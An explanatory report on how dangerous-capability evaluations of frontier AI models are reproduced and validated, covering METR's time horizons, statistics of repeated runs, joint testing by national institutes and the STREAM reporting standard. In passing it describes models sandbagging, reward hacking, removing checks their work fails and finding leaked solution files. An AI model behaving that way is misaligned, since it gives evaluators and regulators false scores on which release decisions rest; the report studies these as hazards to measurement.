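# Reproducing dangerous-capability evaluations and validating what they measure

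## What a dangerous-capability evaluation claims, and two ways to check it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause large-scale harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research. Testers evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and try to do so before release, while the developer can still restrict or withhold a model.

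A reader can check the result in two ways. Reproduction means getting a consistent result again, either through a re-run with the original code and model or through a replication with an independent implementation of the test. Validation means gathering evidence that the score supports the claim based on it, for instance that the model could guide an amateur through work with a pathogen. A result can pass one check and fail the other, and the documents that govern AI testing do not always distinguish the two terms.

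### Who runs the tests and what rests on them

Developers test their own models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of the practice, describes how they use the results. A developer publishes a safety framework that names capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. The developer then uses tests to help judge whether a new model has reached one of these thresholds, and on that basis decides which safeguards the model needs and whether to continue developing it. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* ties to specific operational commitments. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership approves or rejects the resulting recommendations, and a board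 committee oversees those decisions.

Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). So do independent organisations such as METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers increasingly rely on outside testers before a release, but that these testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

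Dangerous-capability tests carry legal weight in the European Union. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) name three parties who may run them under the AI Act: the model's provider, the EU's AI Office, and independent experts acting for that office. They think a bad result could plausibly lead the AI Office to demand information or mitigations, take the model off the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that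 its systemic risks are acceptable. For the gravest risks, they judge this using tiers that they define themselves in terms of model capabilities. A test score therefore helps determine a model's tier, which in turn helps determine whether the model is released to the public.

### The parts of a test

METR's time horizon is a convenient test to examine in detail because METR publishes so much of the procedure. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

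Any such test starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from AI systems acting on their own. The next component is the task set, which in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* consists of over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as a task's length.

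The model version also matters because one product name can cover several models with different training, tools or safeguards. METR's entry for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is tagged "early". The model attempts each task through a harness, which consists of prompts, tools, memory and control code. METR chooses the harness by trying out options on a small development set, separate from the tasks used for the measurement. This process, called elicitation, aims to draw out the model's best performance before measuring it. Each run has a budget that limits time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). METR makes six independent runs per task, roughly a thousand in all.

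A grader marks each run as a success or a failure. METR's tasks have criteria that software can check, but staff also look for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut that does not show the intended ability. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review those before METR finalizes the scores.

The headline score comes from a curve. METR fits a logistic function to the results, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer. Written in terms of the logarithm of task length, the function is

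p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the fall. At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p reaches 0.8, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/β); with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The curve smooths over a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

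METR's time horizon does not supply the two remaining parts, the threshold and the conclusion. Anyone who wants to act on a time horizon has to say how long is too long, and why. OpenAI, for instance, defines its High threshold for AI self-improvement by the model's impact on the company's own researchers, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests. Someone still has to explain how hours of work on tidy software tasks relate to an effect on a research staff.

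METR itself warns against drawing conclusions from time horizons too quickly. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because real work draws on context that a newcomer lacks, spans many fields, and seldom has a success criterion that a program can check. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. Since May 2026, METR has also marked values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

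Re-running an evaluation can check how the score was obtained from the task set, but no number of re-runs can show whether the score supports the conclusion drawn from it.

### Reproducibility and three kinds of validity

Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results "using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". This describes a fairly strict re-run. A developer may demonstrate reproducibility through successful reproductions by independent third parties, through peer review, or by securely giving the AI Office adequate amounts of data, code and documentation.

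In the same glossary, internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological errors that could undermine them. Evaluators can improve it by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and reading through what the model did. Paskov and colleagues cite work in which changing only the phrasing of questions substantially changed the results, and an experiment in which ten identical runs of GPQA, a science benchmark, gave noisy scores.

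External validity means that results are calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The glossary suggests fairly weak evidence for this, namely documentation of the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is. A developer could accurately describe how its simulated network differs from a bank's without getting any closer to knowing how the model would perform against the bank.

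The Code lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as separate requirements, so a developer whose results reproduce has met one of the three. Its definition of reproducibility blurs this a little by saying that reproducibility allows other researchers and engineers to "validate, reproduce, or improve on" the results. "Validate" can only mean "confirm" there. If it meant "establish validity", a successful re-run would prove validity and the other two requirements would be redundant. The requirements do overlap, since the glossary counts repeated runs under varied conditions as evidence of internal validity. Repetition can expose a fragile result, but it can't show that a stable result means what its author thinks it means.

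Construct validity, which the glossary does not define, is "whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure"; that concept is the construct. The definition comes from *Best Practice* (July 2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that includes those of the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The network wants evaluators to define the construct before they run anything, say what it leaves out, and use it to justify their choice of tasks. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman describe a mismatch in which people claim that a model has mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems.

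Writers disagree on where construct validity belongs. Paskov and colleagues put it inside external validity, whereas the network treats the two as separate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) instead distinguishes construct validity, ecological validity (whether the test setting approximates actual use) and inference validity (which claims the observations can support). The network's arrangement seems the most useful, because a test can lack either kind of validity while having the other. A quiz about laboratory manuals may predict well how a model answers such questions anywhere, yet not measure skill at troubleshooting an experiment. Conversely, an exercise in breaking into a computer may predict little about networks where defenders are watching, even if it measures real hacking skill.

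Engineers have older terms for much of this. NASA's systems engineering handbook separates verification ("Was the end product realized right?") from validation ("Was the right end product realized?"). Verification tests compare a product with its written requirements, generally in a controlled environment and run by technical staff. Validation tests check whether typical users can do their job with the product under realistic conditions. For an AI evaluation, verification means checking whether the harness, the grader and the analysis did what the protocol specified. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its time horizons. That was a verification problem, and outsiders can check that part of the work because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code. Whether software tasks are a good stand-in for the work of an AI researcher is a validation question, which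 fitting the curve correctly can't answer.

The official definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI are still in draft. In August, the US standards agency released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) for comment and invited the public to help define these terms.

### One quiz, four cases

An invented example shows how the two checks combine. A developer writes a quiz of 100 questions on laboratory work, and its model gets 85 right. The developer concludes that the model can help a novice fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. In the bench trial mentioned in the table, novices work on a harmless practice procedure with help from several models.

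| | The score supports the claim | The score does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Others get the score again** | The questions and code are public and anyone can query the model. Other teams get 84 to 86. In a bench trial, novices rescue more procedures with the models that score higher on the quiz. | The questions and code are public and other teams get 84 to 86. But the questions come from a manual in the training data, and on fresh questions about the same skills the model gets 52. |
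| **Others cannot easily get it again** | The questions describe unpublished failures from working laboratories, three biologists grade free-text answers, and the developer has since withdrawn the model. The bench trial favoured the models with higher scores. | An employee typed the questions into a chat window, kept no record of the prompts and graded the answers by eye. The questions ask for definitions of terms. |

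Both cases of a well-supported score depend on the bench trial, which is evidence from outside the quiz. Nothing inside the quiz could have supplied it. The contaminated quiz is the most treacherous of the four, because everything an outsider would normally inspect is in order. (Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, or within the model's reach during the test.)

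The quiz graded by biologists is hard to reproduce because outsiders lack the questions and the model. It is still valid, provided that people who have both would get much the same score twice. If the biologists gave the same answers 60 one week and 90 the next, the quiz would not be valid. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluation in a theory of capability, takes the relevant distinction from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Validity means that a test properly measures its construct, and reliability means that it yields replicable and consistent measurements. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test score and any outside outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the models rather than from noise. A reliability of 0.49 therefore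 caps the correlation at 0.7. Even a reliability of 1 does not guarantee validity, since a quiz can consistently measure something irrelevant.

Another reason to distrust a score that nobody can reproduce is that a single unrepeated 85 has too many possible explanations. The model may have the ability, or the run may have been lucky, the grader lenient, or the analysis wrong, or the developer may have tried six harnesses and reported the best result. Those who ran the test may know which it was, but everyone else has to take their word for it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, argues that reproducing results is the standard way to expose such distortions. It objects that the conclusion that a model is safe enough is far harder to trace and repeat than a capability benchmark score, even though more depends on it.

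The paper is right that a second team can catch mistakes, but it can only catch those it does not share. If it reuses the first team's questions, grader and test environment, it also reproduces their faults. The international network warns that models sometimes look up benchmark answers online, remove the checks that their work fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. If ten teams run the same environment with that file still in it, they may all report similarly inflated scores, and the agreement between them could be mistaken for evidence that the scores are accurate.

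Paskov and colleagues describe a published evaluation that was flawed in its choice of what to test. Meta assessed the safety of its Llama 3 model by measuring how often it complied with requests for harmful content. The evaluation did not account for the fact that users could download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards through further training. Other laboratories could have confirmed the refusal rate without learning much about the danger from someone who had removed the safeguards.

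A score is therefore valid only as evidence for a particular claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) begins validation by stating the claim and what kind of thing it is about, then asks whether the evidence supports it. The contaminated score of 85 is decent evidence that the model can recite a manual but poor evidence that it can rescue an experiment. There are several competing ways to collect better evidence, and they differ by field.

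### Ruling a capability out and ruling one in

A rule-out claim is a claim that a model lacks a capability of concern, and a rule-in claim is a claim that it has one. In April 2025 OpenAI was still making a broad rule-out claim. It said its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

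The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of arguing that a model's risk is low enough. A developer can show that the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe. It can show that the model does not remove a bottleneck, such as the hands-on laboratory skill that experts think novices lack. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with some people using the model and others not, and find no meaningful uplift. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have.

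All three rely on poor performance as evidence that a capability is absent, so the main concern is errors that make a model look weaker than it is. The harness may be clumsy, the token budget may be too small, or graders may mistake a refusal for an inability. The model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The bottleneck argument could also fail if the experts have picked a skill that a real attacker could do without.

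In a rule-in claim, evaluators infer from a model's good performance that it has a dangerous capability. The inference fails when contamination, reward hacking, or tasks much easier than the real thing make the model look more capable than it is.

The same flaw can therefore undermine one claim without affecting the other, or even strengthen the other. Suppose the developer of the invented quiz had set its alarm threshold at 70. If the questions leaked into training and the model still scores only 30, the leak makes the rule-out claim more convincing, because the model failed even with help. If the harness was poor and the model still scores 85, the rule-in claim is unaffected. A critic who finds a flaw has to say whether it raises or lowers the score before anyone can tell whether it matters.

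The value of a reproduction also depends on the direction of the claim. Re-running a weak harness gives the same low score and adds little to a rule-out claim except confidence that the arithmetic was right. A replication with a better harness can overturn that claim with one genuine high score. A lower score from a second team does not necessarily overturn a rule-in claim, because that team may have elicited less of the model's capability.

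Samwald and colleagues focus largely on the errors that threaten rule-out claims. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve, minimise the risk of sandbagging, and give testers the engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower scores. Their risk decisions must also include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. This is presumably because a mistaken rule-out claim can lead to a dangerous model being released without restrictions, which is worse than a mistaken rule-in claim restricting a harmless one.

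Developers now also find themselves in a third position, between the two claims. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. This takes less evidence than claiming that Astra has the capabilities. OpenAI did not have to show that success on its tests would carry over to well-defended targets, only that the tests no longer gave it grounds to claim that it would not.

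## How an evaluation result is reproduced

People who say they have reproduced an evaluation may have done anything from checking the arithmetic to writing a new test. The table lists five kinds of reproduction, starting with the one that repeats the least of the original work.

| What the second team does | What it needs | What agreement shows | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analyses the data | The score of every attempt and a description of the analysis | The headline number follows from the scores | An error in the analysis, or a defensible choice that happens to matter |
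| Re-grades the transcripts | Full records of what the model did, and the grading rules | The scores do not depend on one grader | A careless grader, vague rules or a wrong answer key |
| Re-runs the original code | The tasks, code, settings and model | The score was not a fluke of one run | Chance, an unrecorded setting or a changed model |
| Re-implements the test | The tasks, a written protocol and the model | The score does not depend on one team's code | A bug on either side, or a harness that suits the model better |
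| Writes new questions of the same kind | A definition of the kind, people who can write and check the questions, and the model | The score extends beyond the original questions | Contamination of the old questions, or a new set that is harder or easier |

Agreement between the two teams' results is stronger evidence in the lower rows of the table, because the second team takes less of the first team's work on trust. But even agreement on a new set of questions doesn't show whether questions of that kind have much to do with the harm in the threat model.

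### Re-analysing the same data

Re-analysis takes little compute because nobody has to run a model. METR's correction of its time horizons in March 2026 is a well-documented case. METR intends to fit each model's curve with the horizon h and steepness β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. But its code also penalized steepness, by an amount that grew with β² (METR, 2026). The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the estimated 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

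Before the correction, anyone who ran METR's published code on its published data would have got the same faulty numbers and could have reported a successful reproduction. To catch an error like this, a second analyst has to read the code critically or write new code from a description of the method.

METR then tried other analyses that seemed about as reasonable as its own. Other curve shapes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Under the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, the longest at the time. In one experiment, METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow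 curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Leaving out METR's public tasks, about 15% of the total, also changed most models' 50% time horizons by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

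The human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated. Correcting for that might lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Most of these alternatives give results within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. But most also lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so the differences don't look like random noise. The official values for the strongest models in that data are probably somewhat high.

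### Re-grading the same transcripts

Regrading an evaluation requires a full record of each attempt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to log the tested model's activity and, if another language model grades the attempts, the grader's activity too. It also advises checking such graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

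The answer key may be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The researchers had measured whether agents could predict their own success. If the key wrongly marked a solved task as failed, an agent that was confident it had solved the task looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, almost all of the agents' predictability scores improved.

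Much of the joint testing by national AI institutes has also been about grading. The international network has published three joint exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, in which institutes helped translate over 6,000 prompts covering five categories of harm and compared a language-model grader with human annotators. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which dealt with AI agents and had two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

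For the fraud and leakage strand, the organisers assembled 79 tasks on each risk and translated them from English into eight other languages. A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight model attempted the tasks as agents, and two other models and human annotators graded the attempts. Seah and colleagues measured the discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a model grader and a human disagreed about pass or fail. This rate alone does not determine the error in the pass rate. If a model grader disagrees with humans on 10 tasks in 100, the pass rate shifts by 10 points when every error goes the same way, and not at all when five go each way.

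Singapore ran these tests and sent annotation guides to the other participants, while France and Korea also ran variations of their own. The design therefore compares graders and languages much more than testing sites. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found a similar division of work across all three exercises, in which the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya, for example, wrote fraud tasks and annotated results in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They class the EU's AI Office as having run tests that others designed, which is closer to what a re-run requires. Seah and colleagues say they focused mainly on understanding problems of method rather than on test results. Citing the exercises as independent confirmation of anyone's dangerous-capability score would be a mistake.

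### What a re-run has to hold fixed

A re-run only tests the original result if everything that affects the score stays the same. That covers at least the following:

- The model version and the company that serves it. Providers may serve the same underlying model with different context lengths, or with its numbers stored at lower precision, and the network warns that its capabilities can differ materially as a result. Safeguards have to be on in both runs or off in both.
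- The sampling settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before answering.
- The prompts, word for word. Princeton University's researchers found that agents can fail when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning.
- The tools and the test environment. In some of the datasets that Seah and colleagues drew on, a language model made up the tools' replies, so the same action could get different replies. They wrote tools with fixed behaviour instead, which gave up some flexibility for consistency.
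- The budget of tokens and time, since a larger one can raise the score.
- The number of attempts and the rule for combining them. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts scores 83% if the rule asks for at least one success in five. METR currently describes six runs per task, whereas its March note gives typically eight, with some variation.
- The grader. If it is a language model, its version, prompt and marking scheme all matter.

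Even then, the outputs will vary. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the network notes that other sources remain, such as how a provider groups requests into batches. Princeton researchers made over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions.

The network suggests running a small trial first, to see whether scores are broadly in line with those the developer reported. This is a sensible way to find a broken set-up, but it makes the second result less independent, because a team that stops debugging once its scores match the developer's will tend to confirm them.

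Guidance on reproducing evaluation results is recent. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers every stage from design to documentation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft opened for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

### How far two scores can differ by chance

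Suppose a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how far the score would typically stray from the true rate, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving its width takes 400 questions. If many of the questions are variations on one another, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR computes its intervals by resampling whole families as well as tasks and attempts.

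The formula lumps together two kinds of chance. A model may do better or worse on the same question from one run to the next, and the test writer may happen to have picked questions that suit it. Let q be the model's chance of success on a particular question. Write W for the average of q(1 − q) over all questions of that kind, which captures the run-to-run noise, and B for the variance of q between questions. With k attempts per question,

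variance of the score = (W/k + B)/n

When k = 1 this equals p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error above.

A model might always succeed on a third of the questions, never succeed on another third, and succeed half the time on the rest, which is roughly the pattern METR saw in GPT-5. For such a model, W is 0.083 and B is 0.167. In 95% of cases, two single runs on the same 100 questions will differ by less than about 8 points. Single runs on two different sets of 100 questions can easily differ by up to 14 points. Six attempts per question narrow the interval for the success rate on the wider class of questions from about 10 points either way to a little over 8. Narrowing it below 8 requires more questions, however many attempts the model makes at each one.

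Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two targets separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the usual method, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

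Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, a regression in which the chance of success depends on the model and on the difficulty of the question, and the difficulties follow a common distribution. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%, one with word problems about small tables of data and one on spotting invalid logical arguments. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same logic problem, but their performance varied more across different table problems than across different logic problems. A re-run of the same table problems should therefore come closer to the first score than a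 re-run of the same logic problems.

For most dangerous-capability claims the relevant figure is generalized accuracy, because a would-be attacker's questions won't be the hundred that the developer tested. Its interval is reliable only to the extent that the test questions resemble a random sample from the wider class, and benchmark writers seldom draw a random sample. The interval also doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that researchers are urged to report 95% intervals but are given no advice for small samples or language-model graders, although both are common.

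### When every attempt fails

The formula breaks down when a model fails every run, which is the kind of result used to support a rule-out claim. If a model fails 10 times out of 10, p and the standard error are both 0, even though ten runs can't establish that the true success rate is 0.

A better approach is to calculate the highest true success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of ten failures in ten runs. If the runs are independent and the true rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If all n runs fail and n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, or about 3% for 100 runs and 1% for 300.

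These bounds matter because an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all ten test runs about 60% of the time. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts with the same model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

If a second team also gets ten failures in ten runs, the two results agree, but the combined upper bound on the model's success rate is still 14%. This bound applies only to the task the teams tested, and it assumes that the failures were independent. If a missing software package made the task impossible, all twenty runs failed for the same reason and provide no evidence about the model's ability.

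### Rebuilding the test and adding tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced Vivaria, its in-house evaluation software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It also enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It revised another 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

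METR published enough comparisons to separate the two changes for three models. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software made very little difference on the new suite. On the old one, GPT-4o and o3 did worse under Inspect, although their horizons stayed within the original confidence intervals. METR points out that those intervals account for drawing a new set of tasks, so they are too wide for comparing two runs on the same tasks. It therefore also used a paired test, which compares the runs task by task, and found that both models had scored significantly higher under Vivaria. It suspects that Vivaria's prompts and control code helped the models perform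 slightly better.

Changing the tasks had larger effects. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though random noise in the runs also contributed. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

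It is hard to write new questions of the same kind that match the old set on difficulty. When NIST examined GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. A new set could match the old one on those labels and still be much easier for a model. A higher score on the new set would then be little evidence of whether the first result was right.

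The new suite reduced the uncertainty at the top end. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But only 5 of those 31 tasks have measured human times; the rest have estimated times.

METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in its original data, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. It was also checking its own work and reused most of its tasks. A replication by another organisation, with its own code and newly written tasks, would be a more demanding test.

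### What shared software can do

Inspect and Moonshot, the framework Singapore used for the joint exercise, do routine work that each team would otherwise have to program itself, such as querying models, handling errors and logging results. Both include many public benchmarks. The network expects such frameworks to reduce one-off programming mistakes and make tests easier for others to repeat. They also make disputes easier to settle, because two teams whose logs have the same format can compare them attempt by attempt.

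Two teams using the same framework can still run different tests, because each has to choose the prompts, token budget, model provider and grader. A difference in any of these can change the score. The framework can help teams record their choices but can't ensure that they match. Evaluators may also be tempted to use a benchmark for claims it was never meant to support because it is already installed and convenient.

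Widespread use of one framework also makes its faults harder to notice. METR could detect the difference between Vivaria and Inspect because it had two systems to compare. Evaluators who have used only Inspect will have to write a second implementation to make the same check.

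## What an evaluation report has to disclose

A second team can hold an evaluation's settings fixed only if the first team wrote them down. For most readers, the only record is the model report (also called a system card or model card), in which a developer publishes its tests of a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for these reports. The standard so far covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and checked whether the standard's wording was clear by having five people use a late draft to score two published reports.

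STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Information the developer published elsewhere doesn't count, because the report is supposed to put all the evidence in one place.

### Repeating a test and judging its conclusion

The table sorts the six groups by what a reader can do with the information.

| Group | What the report should give | Main use |
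|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and threat model the test bears on, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | Judging the conclusion |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Repeating the test |
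| Model elicitation (3) | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools, sampling settings and budget | Repeating the test, and judging whether it drew out the model's best |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Telling whether a second result agrees with the first |
| Baseline performance (5) | How well people did on the test, who they were and how they worked, or else another point of comparison | Judging the conclusion |
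| Results interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements | Judging the conclusion |

McCaslin and colleagues say that outsiders need many of the construction and elicitation details to reproduce a result in a similar setting. But even a report with full marks would seldom contain enough to re-run the original test. Full credit for elicitation requires the temperature and the limits on time and tokens, but only examples of the prompts, where possible. For agentic tests, a general description of the tools is enough. The report need include only one test question. A second team could use these details to write its own test of the same kind, but it would need the rest from the developer to run the original. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit because the model, the harness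 or the questions may be private.

To meet the criteria for judging a conclusion, a report has to explain how the developer interpreted the score. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer gives its model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. It registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence for that skill, because picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping someone at a bench. The test can therefore support a rule-out claim much better than a rule-in claim, but a reader who saw only the score would have to guess that the developer had interpreted it this way.

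Another criterion is whether the report states what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. The invented developer in that example told two government institutes beforehand that it would raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions held. One was an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and another was a score above the expert average on two or more benchmarks. Registering such conditions in advance makes it harder to change the threshold once the scores are in, but it doesn't show that the threshold was appropriate.

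STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can comply even if its evaluations or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as it gives readers the information they need to notice the flaws. They also warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

STREAM is meant to let outsiders spot a flawed test, but it has a gap, because none of its 28 criteria deals specifically with contamination, reward hacking or sandbagging. The developer of the invented quiz in the opening section, whose model scored 85 on questions from a manual in its training data, could do very well under STREAM by describing the quiz's questions, graders, prompts and threshold impeccably. With no criterion specifically for contamination, the developer might not have to mention the manual.

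### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. The reports predate STREAM, so the developers could not have written them with the standard in mind.

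For most of the benchmarks, two analysts separately compared the text with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short.

STREAM's 28 criteria include alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones. Counting only one alternative in each case leaves 23 criteria. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly for some benchmark, and met eight of the 16 fully.

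The figure of 16 makes the reports look better than they are, because it pools the best reporting from anywhere in them. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

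No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have overturned the conclusion. The missing elicitation details mainly hinder anyone repeating the test, while the other two omissions make it harder to judge what the test shows.

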